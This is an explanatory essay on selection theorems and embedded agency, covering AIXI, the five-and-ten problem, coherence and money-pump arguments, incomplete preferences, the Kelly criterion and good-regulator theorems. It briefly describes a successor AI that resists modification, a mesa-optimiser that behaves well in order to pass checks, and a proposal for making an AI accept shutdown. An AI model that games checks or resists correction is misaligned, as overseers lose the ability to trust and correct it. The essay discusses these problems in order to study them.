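# Selection theorems and the embedded agency subproblems

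## What are the embedded agency subproblems, and what is a selection theorem?

An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. People, animals and robots are all embedded agents. Each is a small part of its environment, is made of the same kind of matter, and can change itself by acting on that matter. Most formal theories of rational choice instead describe an agent that stands outside its environment and exchanges signals with it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems that arise when those theories are applied to embedded agents, and divides them into four subproblems: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. Demski and Garrabrant, both researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI, first released the survey in 2018 and substantially revised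 it in August 2020.

A selection theorem is a mathematical result about what kind of agent a selection process favours. Evolution, market competition and the training of neural networks are all such processes, because they keep some systems and discard others according to how they perform. The researcher John Wentworth proposed the term, and a programme for finding more such results, in September 2021. Evolution has already produced creatures that live inside their world and manage reasonably well there, so the hope is that results about what evolution favours might reveal how they do it, though such results might reveal only which creatures to expect.

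### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant introduce the problem through two characters. The first, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels. He is clever enough to fully model every game he might be playing. He may not know which one he is playing, but for each one he knows what any sequence of presses would lead to. He isn't in the game, so he never has to think about himself.

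Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, and nobody has given her a function to optimize. Her next action is part of that environment, and she will take only one, so it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the ones she doesn't take. The world is bigger than she is, so she can't fit an accurate, detailed model of it in her head. She can change her own mind's workings, but may damage her goals in the process. She is also made of parts, which may start to work against her.

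Theorists understand Alexei well. The standard formal model of him is AIXI, an idealised learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives each program describing such an environment a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run this procedure exactly, so none of the computable environments AIXI considers contains AIXI itself. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AIXI therefore cannot regard itself as embedded or consider other agents of its own kind.

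AIXI is further from being computable than Hutter first thought. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, described its choices as limit-computable, meaning that some program could converge on them given ever more time. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI is not limit-computable by default, although a version that comes within a small margin of the best expected reward is. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because its definition assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its way of choosing. A model of agency is dualistic in this sense when the agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs.

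Unlike Alexei, an embedded agent such as Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about itself and improve itself, and consists of parts similar to those of the environment. Each feature inspired one of the four subproblems, in the same order, but Demski and Garrabrant warn that the subproblems are not a partition, since they are "very entangled with each other". For example, an agent can improve itself because it consists of parts. A world much larger than the agent may also contain copies of it, so that the same decision gets made in several places and it is no longer clear where the agent's outputs enter the world. Because of these connections, a result that deals with one feature by assuming away another is less useful than it appears.

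### The four subproblems

The decision theory subproblem is to work out what it means for an embedded agent to choose. The usual method, arg max, takes a function from actions to rewards and returns the action with the highest reward, but Emmy has no such function to start from. Demski and Garrabrant list three major open problems. The first is logical counterfactuals, or how to reason about what would happen if you took action B when you can prove that you will take action A. The second is how to act in an environment that contains copies of yourself or trustworthy predictions of what you will do. The third is logical updatelessness. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to, but nobody knows how to apply this when the earlier self had not yet worked out the logical consequences of its beliefs.

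Demski and Garrabrant's five-and-ten problem shows how badly a simple agent design can fail. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. It knows its own source code and that of its tiny universe. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Suppose there were a proof of "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing". The agent would find the proof and take the five, which would make the statement true. The first half would hold because the agent gets five dollars, and the second because the agent doesn't take the ten and in logic a false premise implies anything. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result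 in mathematical logic, states that a system able to prove this about a statement can prove the statement itself. So, given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the five. Adding a little uncertainty about the hardware often does not help. People take the ten without difficulty, and Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making does something nobody yet understands.

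The embedded world-models subproblem is how an agent can maintain a good model of a world much larger than the model. An ordinary Bayesian learner starts with a set of complete hypotheses and updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. Many of the guarantees for this method depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. An agent inside its world cannot easily meet that condition, because a complete hypothesis would have to include a complete description of the agent. Without realizability, the agent's beliefs may oscillate forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its beliefs about cause and effect may be wrong.

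One major open problem under this heading is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already believes. Emmy could know the exact laws of physics and the starting state of the universe and still work out very little of what they imply. Another is multi-level modelling, the problem of keeping several models of the same world, such as one of tables and one of atoms, and moving between them. A third is the ontological crisis, which occurs when an agent discovers that its model, or even its goal, uses categories that do not exist in the real world. The longer list adds anthropic reasoning, which is about how many copies of oneself exist, and naturalized induction, the problem of learning a model of the world that includes the learner.

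Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds a successor more capable than itself. The initial agent decides exactly what the successor will be, but the successor is far more intelligent, so each has all the power in a different sense. Demski and Garrabrant count self-improvement, and even ordinary learning over a lifetime, as cases of the same problem, because an embedded agent's future self is part of its environment. Vingean reflection is the question of how to trust an agent whose exact choices you can't predict. A traveller does something similar when she plans a driving route and leaves the individual steps to her later self. Löb's theorem is an obstacle here too, because a formal agent that trusts its future self on the basis of trusting its own reasoning becomes inconsistent. Value learning is the successor's task of learning the goals of a less intelligent and inconsistent predecessor.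 Corrigibility is the problem of getting a successor to permit modifications that it has an incentive to resist. Goodhart's law makes all of these problems harder, because a measure that tracks what you want tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises hard for the measure.

Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against each other. An agent that wants to save the world may decide it needs money and set up a subsystem that pursues only money, and that subsystem may then propose plans that wreck the world to make more of it. Conflicts can also arise by accident. A powerful search through a rich space of programs may find a mesa-optimiser, a program that is itself searching for something, and its objective need only resemble the original one on the cases the search checked. Such a program could even behave well in order to pass those checks. Evolution,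 for example, selected for reproduction but produced organisms that want many other things. The open problem is how to build an optimiser that does not give rise to adversarial optimisers, deliberately or by accident, perhaps first in restricted cases such as induction.

### Selection theorems and type signatures

*Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) defines a selection theorem as a result about which agent type signatures will be selected for in some broad class of environments. The selection could come from natural selection, machine-learning training or economic profitability, for example. "Type signature" is a programming term for the kinds of input a function accepts and the kind of output it returns. Adding one and multiplying by two are different functions, but they have the same signature because each turns a number into a number. An agent's type signature covers its representation,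 interfaces and embedding. Representation is what the agent's main components are and what mathematical objects can represent them. Interfaces are the inputs and outputs that connect the components to each other and to the environment. Embedding is how this abstract description relates to the physical or other low-level system that implements the agent.

*Understanding Selection Theorems*, an explanatory essay from 2022, illustrates this with floor-cleaning robots. One robot wants polish on a mopped floor until the polish is applied, then wants it off, so it applies and removes polish endlessly. It also treats its current camera image as the state of the world, so if someone holds up a photograph of another room, it behaves as though it were there. Another robot has a sound plan but issues it in English, so it stands beside its mop repeating "pick up mop". A commenter corrected the essay's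 explanation of the polishing fault. The essay had attributed it to the robot's goal taking the current room as an input, but a well-behaved robot's goal may do that too. The difference is that the well-behaved robot's goal outputs a number for each state of the room, which the robot tries to raise, whereas the faulty robot's goal may output an action or a preferred next state for each one, and such preferences can be circular.

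Wentworth identifies all three parts for coherence theorems, which show that any strategy not dominated by another can be described as maximising expected utility. The representation is a utility function and a probability distribution. At the interfaces, both components take in the outcomes of bets, and the environment specifies those outcomes in advance. Observations come in and update the distribution by Bayes' rule, and the actions that go out are those with the highest expected utility. In the embedding, the agent interacts with its environment only through the specified bets, and the utility function and distribution relate to the underlying machinery by behavioural equivalence, meaning that the agent acts as if it had them.

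The word "embedding" can mislead. Every account of an agent must specify an embedding in Wentworth's sense, and a description of Alexei counts as one. The theorem's embedding is of this kind, because an agent that meets the world only through a menu of bets is separated from it, as Alexei is from his game by a screen and controller. The theorem assumes this boundary rather than deriving it. Behavioural equivalence also leaves open whether anything inside the agent corresponds to a utility function. Wentworth does not claim otherwise. In his view, most such theorems take part of the signature for granted, in many cases tacitly, and prove only the rest. He adds that in the coherence theorems neither the assumptions nor the resulting signature quite fit real agents.

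A selection theorem also doesn't have to mention selection. Wentworth allows it to state a property of optima, of most optima, or of "broad" optima, which are solutions that still perform well when their parameters change slightly. Coherence theorems, for example, show that some strategies do strictly worse than others without addressing where strategies come from. Using such a theorem to make a prediction requires further premises, which *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) spells out: the space of strategies must contain the better ones, the selection process must be able to find them, and the theorem's assumptions must fit the process.

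Natural selection will never produce a superb organism if every similar design is poor, because it has no path to that organism. Training by gradient descent has the same limitation, since it adjusts a network's parameters in small steps. Wentworth (2021), in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, notes that most existing theorems concern only optimality, and expects the important ones to come from studying optima that are broad and that survive changes in the environment. A more basic objection, from a reader's review of *Selection Theorems*, is that some powerful systems, such as language models that have had only their initial training on text, do not match the usual picture of an agent, so theorems about agents could miss them. The reviewer would prefer theorems about whatever optimisation produces.

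### What would count as an answer

A selection theorem could solve one of Demski and Garrabrant's subproblems as posed, supply a constraint or evidence, or replace the subproblem with another question.

Demski and Garrabrant would count a subproblem as solved once they understood Emmy as well as AIXI lets them understand Alexei. The solution need not be a program that anyone could run. They compare this to computer science, where an algorithm far too slow to use may still be worth studying because it explains something about the fast ones. But the idealisation must keep the features that made the problem hard.

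Direct attempts, made without selection, show how demanding that is. The obvious fix for AIXI is to have it predict its own actions by the same rule it uses for everything else. Wyeth and Hutter found that, if an adversary picks the actions, this variant can fail to learn even an environment that gives the agent no observations and returns each action, a zero or a one, as the reward. Rescaling the predictions so that they form proper probabilities restores learning in deterministic environments.

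*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gets further with agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agents themselves. Such an agent can treat what it learns about itself as evidence about others like it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself expects the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. Genewein and colleagues credit this work with addressing AIXI's inability to model itself or its equals as part of the environment. However, the work relies on reflective oracles, which are idealised devices that answer questions about machines that can themselves consult the device. Demski and Garrabrant had already objected that agents built on such oracles need unlimited processing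 power. The construction therefore makes progress on copies and self-reference, but little progress on how an agent can reason about a world larger than itself.

A theorem supplies a constraint when it rules out some answers without giving one. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), which takes the idea of selection arguments from Wentworth, points out that older results show that an agent *can* act optimally by keeping a model of its situation, but not that it must. The paper proves that if an agent has low average regret (shortfall from the best possible performance) on a suitable family of prediction tasks, its internal state must carry the predictive distinctions that those tasks test. Any account of embedded world-models has to be compatible with this result where the theorem's conditions hold. But the theorem gives no method for fitting a useful model of a huge world into a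 much smaller agent. Even weaker evidence can be useful. The fact that humans reliably take the ten dollars is not a theory of counterfactuals, but it is a good reason to think that some workable procedure exists.

Replacement is harder to spot because the new question may have a clean and correct answer. Wentworth's example of a theorem that really is about selection is the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets. Among bettors who face a long run of independent bets and may stake up to everything they own, those who maximise their expected log wealth achieve the highest long-run growth rate with probability one. As Wentworth notes, this gives no fundamental reason to want to maximise log wealth. The theorem predicts which bettors will end up with the money, which is a different question from how to bet. The difference matters for decision theory because Emmy's difficulty was to say what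 makes one action better than another, and a forecast of which choosers survive could be entirely right without addressing that. Demski and Garrabrant remark that evolution built human brains by brute-force search without "understanding" any of this, and they hope that future AI developers will not have to rely heavily on the same method.

A selection theorem can be more useful for one subproblem than for another, and the best fit is subsystem alignment. Decision theory, world-models and delegation are mostly about how an agent could reason well, whereas subsystem alignment is largely about what a search over many candidates will find. A theorem that predicted which searches produce mesa-optimisers, and with what objectives, would therefore address subsystem alignment as originally stated, though it would not provide a method for designing a search that produces none.

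## What do the classical theorems prove about the agents that survive selection?

The results Wentworth offered as selection theorems predate his programme. They include the coherence theorems, the Kelly criterion, a repaired version of the good regulator theorem, and his own argument that an agent with internal state behaves like a committee. Except for the Kelly criterion, they predict what selection will produce only if we add the premises Wentworth spelled out.

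### Money pumps and expected utility

An action's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the action leads to outcome o with probability p(o), and the agent assigns that outcome the number U(o), this average is the sum of p(o) × U(o) over all outcomes. Coherence arguments connect expected utility with dominance. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

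Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, in each case strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. She starts with tea. A trader offers her cocoa for the tea and a penny, then coffee for the cocoa and a penny, then tea for the coffee and a penny. She accepts every offer and ends up with tea again, three cents poorer. This is a money pump, and refusing all three offers would have dominated accepting them. A Dutch book exploits inconsistent beliefs in a similar way. If she thinks rain tomorrow is 60% likely and no rain is also 60% likely, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. She spends $1.20 and gets back a dollar whether or not it rains.

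The best-known theorem in this area, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, mentions no trades or losses at all. It concerns preferences among lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. An agent's preferences fit expected utility maximisation if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
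- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: a preference for X over Y survives when the agent faces the same chance of getting some third lottery instead.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y better than Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another mixture is worse.

The tea drinker violates transitivity, and the money pump is the penalty.

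The coherence theorems can predict how evolved or trained agents behave only if the environment contains trades that make incoherent agents lose. An animal with circular preferences loses nothing if its habitat never offers a sequence of choices that takes it around the circle. Wentworth lists other assumptions that usually go unstated: something money-like to lose, no internal state in the agent, and no complications from the agent predicting itself. He thinks the theorems apply most easily to financial markets. Coherence arguments also measure losses by the agent's own preferences, whereas evolution selects for leaving descendants, so an agent could be perfectly consistent in pursuing something that gets it killed.

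Even where the theorems apply, they may predict very little. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, suppose a robot only twitches, and U(h, a) is 1 if the robot's policy is to take action a after history h (everything that has happened so far), and 0 otherwise. The robot earns the maximum at every step by twitching as it does. It is a utility maximiser and nobody can money-pump it, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. The worry about advanced AI concerns goal-directed systems, which Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Shah's point is that coherence alone does not imply this kind of goal-directedness.

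One reply is that real selection processes eliminate such utility functions. A training process that scores later outcomes will give a system a lower score for going round in circles, even if some exotic function over histories makes the circles optimal. Shah accepts this and expects people to build goal-directed systems, but he notes that the reply relies on an extra premise, for example that there is some resource the agent doesn't value for its own sake. Grace defends a conclusion weaker than entailment, that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directedness. One reader objected that this leaves the original gap open, since any agent's behaviour can still be described as maximising some utility function. For a selection theorem, the missing premise is at least easy to find, because a selection process comes with its own measure of success. But most of the prediction then comes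 from that measure rather than from the axioms.

Researchers have also tested language models against the axioms, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews the results. Chen and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 was highly but imperfectly consistent when choosing what to buy on a budget. Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) found smaller departures from rational choice in later generations of models, and Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models largely satisfied the expected utility axioms, though some had unappealing goals. A coherence theorem would lead one to expect this trend. But the trend is weak evidence that money pumps or anything like them caused it, since a model could also learn consistent choices from its training text.

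### Preferences with gaps

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) makes a more basic complaint. It reviews the theorems usually cited as coherence theorems and finds none showing that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk pursuing a dominated strategy. Neither the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem nor Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences, mentions dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do mention sure losses, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest. By that theorem, a policy is not strictly dominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that rules nothing out. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

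The completeness axiom rules out preferential gaps, so it requires more than that an agent pick something when facing two options. Thornley distinguishes these gaps from indifference, the other way to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take either, but will prefer the first if it gains a dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but an extra dollar with the egg probably won't give her one, because she has a preferential gap between the two.

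Gaps in her preferences can expose her to a money pump. If she starts with the egg and a dollar, she may swap them for the album, since she has no preference between the two options. She may then swap the album for the egg alone, since she has no preference there either, and she has lost a dollar. However, her preferences didn't force her to make either trade. To block the loss, Thornley proposes that she never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, this policy has her keep the album, because the egg alone is worse than what she gave up. She never has to act against a preference, because she doesn't prefer the egg alone to the album. The argument assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which trades are coming, and that she can reason backwards from them. Thornley holds that if she lacks this foresight,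 her loss shows a lack of knowledge or reasoning ability, and her preferences need not be at fault.

The gap in the argument also affects the other axioms. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of money pumps for all four axioms in 2022, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called its title plainly wrong because the theorems exist and concern a kind of coherence. The commenter also found completeness reasonable and asked for a concrete example of a powerful and useful system without it. Thornley replied that he was using earlier writers' definition and did not dispute that some theorems are relevant to coherence. The disagreement over the title is mostly about wording, and it doesn't affect his substantive point that if the theorems assume completeness, they cannot show that selection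 produces it.

### Agents as committees

Wentworth had already built a theory on the fact that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent that prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and likes both toppings together best. Between pepperoni and mushroom, it prefers whichever it already has, so no trader can get it to trade in a circle. No ordinary utility function over toppings describes these preferences, because unequal utilities would make the agent swap one way and equal utilities would make it willing to swap both ways.

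A committee of two members, each with a veto, does fit these preferences. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. Each pizza has a pair of utilities, one for each member. Plain cheese is (0, 0), pepperoni is (1, 0), mushroom is (0, 1), and the pizza with both is (1, 1). The agent accepts a trade whenever at least one number rises and neither falls. Wentworth shows that this construction works for any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences.

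This matters for systems with internal state, such as financial markets. The distribution of wealth among a market's traders is a hidden variable. Two markets with identical prices may respond differently to the same offer because different traders hold the money. A market will not move spontaneously from one distribution of wealth to another, since the traders who would lose money would refuse, so it behaves as if its preferences did not rank the two. A market can therefore be impossible to exploit and still have no utility function. Wentworth uses the economists' phrase for this, "nonexistence of a representative agent", though two readers who searched the economics literature found no general proof, and a bounty had not produced one either.

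The argument assumes consistent preferences and allows the agent's choices to depend on its history. It concludes that the agent behaves like a committee whose members each have a utility function, rather than like an agent with a single one. The committee's choices are Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative would help one member without hurting another. Wentworth worked this out only for choices without uncertainty and left the probabilistic version as a conjecture. He also suggested that the result supports the idea of the human mind as a set of negotiating parts. That inference is shaky because any agent with consistent but incomplete preferences can be described as a committee, so the description is little evidence of separate parts inside.

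Nate Soares of MIRI changed Wentworth's mind in 2023. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023) sets out their disagreement. One speaker concedes that a system nobody can pump for money need not have a utility function, but adds that the system must also not pass up free money. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) explains that the pizza committee can fail this second requirement.

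In their example, John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy, while David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. If they hold a mushroom pizza and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the trade, and if they hold anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. Before trading starts, they could sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability, which can differ between them. Raising John's probability makes anchovy more likely, and raising David's makes it less likely, so some pair of probabilities leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged. The only net effect is that they sometimes get pepperoni where they would have got mushroom, which both prefer.

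Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with such gaps have an incentive to close them, and that they maximise a utility function once they have done so. They acknowledge that the argument depends on the two members having the same beliefs about future offers and on bargaining not breaking down. They also note that the members are strangely short-sighted when trading but far-sighted when signing. They suggest that a designer, evolution or gradient descent could set the preferences beforehand, which would remove this oddity and make the argument one about selection.

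Thornley replied that an agent that sees both trades coming doesn't need the contract, because it can accept the anchovy and then trade it for the pepperoni. An agent that can't see them coming doesn't know what it has missed, so it has no reason to change. Only the outside optimiser has a reason to change the agent, and only if it has information about which opportunities are likely. Suppose an agent picks A with probability p and B otherwise. Suppose also that half the time picking A means missing a better version of A, and the other half picking B means missing a better version of B. The chance of a miss is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for every p, so giving the agent a fixed preference doesn't reduce it.

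Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned this defence into theorems. The agent looks ahead at the plans it finds acceptable and picks any that was not strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, even under uncertainty, if it knows what choices may lie ahead. Wentworth objected that such an agent picks a plan at the outset and then acts like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen's paper gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but its choice was still arbitrary. The disagreement matters for Thornley's proposal to use gaps in an AI's preferences to make it accept being shut down, because Wentworth thinks that only the AI's behaviour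 after it picks a plan counts there.

Another critic granted that such agents are possible, but argued that each has a similarly powerful and often simpler counterpart with complete preferences. If that is right, we cannot use dominance to predict which of the two selection will produce. That would depend on which is easier to find, and none of these theorems addresses that.

### The Kelly criterion

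The Kelly criterion gives a more definite answer because it specifies how selection works. Suppose a bettor faces a long run of independent bets at even odds and wins each with probability p. Staking a fraction f of current wealth multiplies it by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. After n bets and k wins, starting wealth has grown by a factor of

(1 + f)^k × (1 − f)^(n − k).

Take the logarithm and divide by n to get the average growth rate per bet. As n increases, the share of wins k/n settles at p, by the law of large numbers, so the growth rate settles at

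g(f) = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

This is also the expected change in log wealth from a single bet, so the bettors who come out ahead are those who maximise expected log wealth. Setting the derivative to zero gives p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), so f = 2p − 1. With a 60% chance of winning, the best stake is 20% of wealth. The growth rate is then 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8 ≈ 0.020, or roughly 2% a round.

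| Share of wealth staked | Growth of expected wealth per round | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | about 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | about 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | about −0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | ruin at the first loss |

Expected wealth keeps rising with the stake, so a bettor who maximises it stakes everything. After ten rounds, that bettor's expected wealth is more than six times the starting wealth. But all of it comes from the 0.6% of cases with ten straight wins, in which the bettor holds 1,024 times the starting wealth. In every other case the bettor has nothing. Over 100 rounds, the bettor's chance of avoiding ruin is less than one in a billion trillion. A bettor who instead stakes 20% each round and wins 60 times ends with about seven and a half times the starting wealth.

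Which type of bettor dominates depends on how long the process has run relative to the population's size, and on whether the bettors' luck is shared. If a million bettors each stake everything every round, and their luck is independent, about 6,000 are still in the game after ten rounds. Together they hold about 6.2 million times one bettor's starting wealth, while a million bettors who stake 20% would together hold only about 1.5 million times that amount. Selection on total wealth at that point would favor staking everything. By round 40, the chance that any of the all-in bettors remains is only about one in 750. If they had all bet on the same coin toss, a single loss would have wiped out every one of them.

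The theorem assumes probabilities, money and a menu of bets, as the coherence theorems do, and derives a specific utility function. It also connects with the committee argument. Wentworth notes that a market of only Kelly bettors behaves like a single expected utility maximiser, though markets in general need not.

### From good regulators to gooder ones

None of the theorems so far requires an agent to contain anything in particular, but *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) seemed to. It considered devices such as thermostats that keep some outcome steady while the system around them changes. It claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates, meaning that the two match in structure. Making a model would then be necessary, whereas engineers had regarded it as optional. More than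 1,700 works have cited the paper, according to *A straightforward explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), but whether it proves its title is still debated.

In the proof, the system's state S and the regulator's response R together determine an outcome Z. A good regulator minimises the entropy of Z, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. Suppose the regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state. It could make Z more predictable by always producing whichever of the two is already more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces a single outcome for each state. Any randomness left in its response makes no difference to the outcome, so the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state. This makes R a function of S, which is all the word "model" means in the theorem.

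Trivial policies meet this standard. If the outcome is the difference between S and R, a regulator that copies its input to its output keeps the outcome at zero and counts as a model of the system, however complicated the system is. If the outcome depends only on R, a regulator that always does the same thing also qualifies, because a constant is a function of any variable. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state of the system perfectly. Wentworth calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper (*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, 2021).

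His first repair gives the regulator an observation X in place of S. The simplest regulator that maximises expected utility then behaves as if it calculated the probability of each state given X and chose its response from those probabilities alone. A table of responses could behave this way without calculating any probabilities, and artificial-life researchers have built many agents that carry out their tasks with no apparent internal model. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) likewise says that the original theorem, this version and the paper's own extension might help to characterise behaviour but show nothing about internal structure.

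The "gooder regulator" theorem adds two features that force the regulator to store information. The regulator first receives X and chooses what to store in a memory, M. Later it receives a second input, Y, which determines its task, and it chooses its response based on M and Y. M should be as small as possible without making the response any worse.

Suppose X is a morning barometer reading and S is whether it rains. In the afternoon, someone offers the regulator a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and Y is the ticket's price. If the price is always 50 cents, the regulator needs to remember only whether rain is more likely than not. If any price is possible, it needs to remember more. One reading might imply a 60% chance of rain and another 70%. At 65 cents, the regulator should refuse the ticket after the first reading and buy it after the second, so its memory must distinguish them.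 Two readings that imply the same chance of rain never call for different decisions, so a minimal memory doesn't distinguish them. It therefore stores only the probability of rain, in some encoding.

The general proof follows the same steps. If the possible tasks are rich enough that any two different probability distributions over S lead to different best responses on at least one task, then the smallest sufficient memory is equivalent to the Bayesian probability distribution over S given X. For this to apply, selection would have to favour both good outcomes and small memories, and to draw on a wide range of later tasks. A thermostat can do without a model because its task never changes. The theorem requires exact optimality, but newer theorems about world models require only low regret. It shows what information the memory must contain, but it assumes that the agent is divided into an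 observation, a memory and a response, so it does not show that selection would produce an agent with these parts.

### The boundary given in advance

The coherence theorems assume the function that Emmy lacks, because they take each available choice to come with a list of outcomes and their probabilities. An agent might be offered a ticket that pays a dollar only if the agent does not buy it. Buying the ticket makes it worthless, so the agent would pay nothing for it, however confident it was beforehand that it would decline. The price therefore does not measure the agent's belief, as betting prices are usually taken to do. Emmy faces many such bets, since what she will do is one of the facts about her world. The whole difficulty in the five-and-ten problem is to say what the untaken option would have led to, and a theorem that starts from a list of bets already assumes the answer.

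Kelly bettors have an equally clean boundary with their environment. The stake does not affect the coin, and a loss changes only how much money a bettor has, not the bettor's decision rule. The committee argument looks more promising, because Demski and Garrabrant asked about agents whose parts work at cross purposes. But its members have fixed goals and vetoes, and it does not explain how a part with its own goal would arise or gain power. Wentworth wrote in *Selection Theorems* that it "says very little about embeddedness".

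The theorem does not limit the size of the gooder regulator's memory, even though having a memory makes the regulator seem closer to an agent that must fit a model of the world inside its head. The theorem is about the smallest memory that is good enough, however large, whereas Emmy has a fixed amount of room and a world that does not fit. The theorem also assumes that the regulator can calculate the right probabilities. And it treats S as separate from the regulator's memory and next response, but if S were the state of the whole world, it would include both.

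*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) partly removes that separation by treating the world and the regulator as a single closed program. It measures success by how short a program could reproduce the system's output. The paper finds that a simple output under regulation narrows down what the world could be like but cannot in general prove that the regulator carries information about the world, so it turns to a probabilistic version instead.

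Wentworth suspected that one variant would lead to a problem of embedded agency. When a regulator with imperfect information minimises entropy, its best response to one observation depends on how it would respond to others, because producing an outcome lowers entropy only if that outcome is already common. This resembles the position of an agent whose choice in one situation cannot be evaluated apart from its whole policy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* set out to find such a problem and concluded that it does not arise.

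## Must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of the world, since the world is its own best model. Engineers have since trained many "model-free" agents, which learn what to do without explicitly learning how their environment works, and some of them handle a wide range of tasks. These agents either work without a world model or have acquired one implicitly through training. A world model here means information from which someone could predict how actions affect the environment.

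Several theorems from 2024 onwards support the second explanation for agents that are capable enough. The good regulator theorem could not settle this, because a device that always does the same thing can satisfy it. The main new theorems assume that the agent meets a standard of performance across many tasks. This standard can be somewhat below the best possible performance, and the theorems don't assume that the agent's preferences satisfy any axioms.

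### Coping with change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied agents that must keep performing well when their environment changes. In one example, a doctor moves to a new ward where the patients have all received some treatment. She knows about the treatment, but she can't experiment on the patients to find out how it has changed the usual link between symptoms and risk. To keep making good decisions, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A causal model contains this kind of information. It specifies which variables influence which, and how strongly, so it can be used to predict the effects of intervening on one of them.

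Richens and Everitt proved that an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects an agent's success from the agent's decisions alone. The proof assumes that the agent makes near-optimal decisions after every intervention of a simple kind, such as fixing a variable's value or shifting it by a set amount, and after every random mixture of such interventions. The model is exact if the agent is optimal. If the agent has a little regret, the model's errors are roughly proportional to that regret, and the observer may miss weak causal links.

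The proof works by finding tipping points. If the doctor should admit a patient after one intervention and discharge him after another, then at some mixture of the two the better decision changes. That mixture depends on the probabilities in the environment, so each tipping point reveals something about them. With enough tipping points, the observer can work out the whole model, including relations between variables that the agent never sees.

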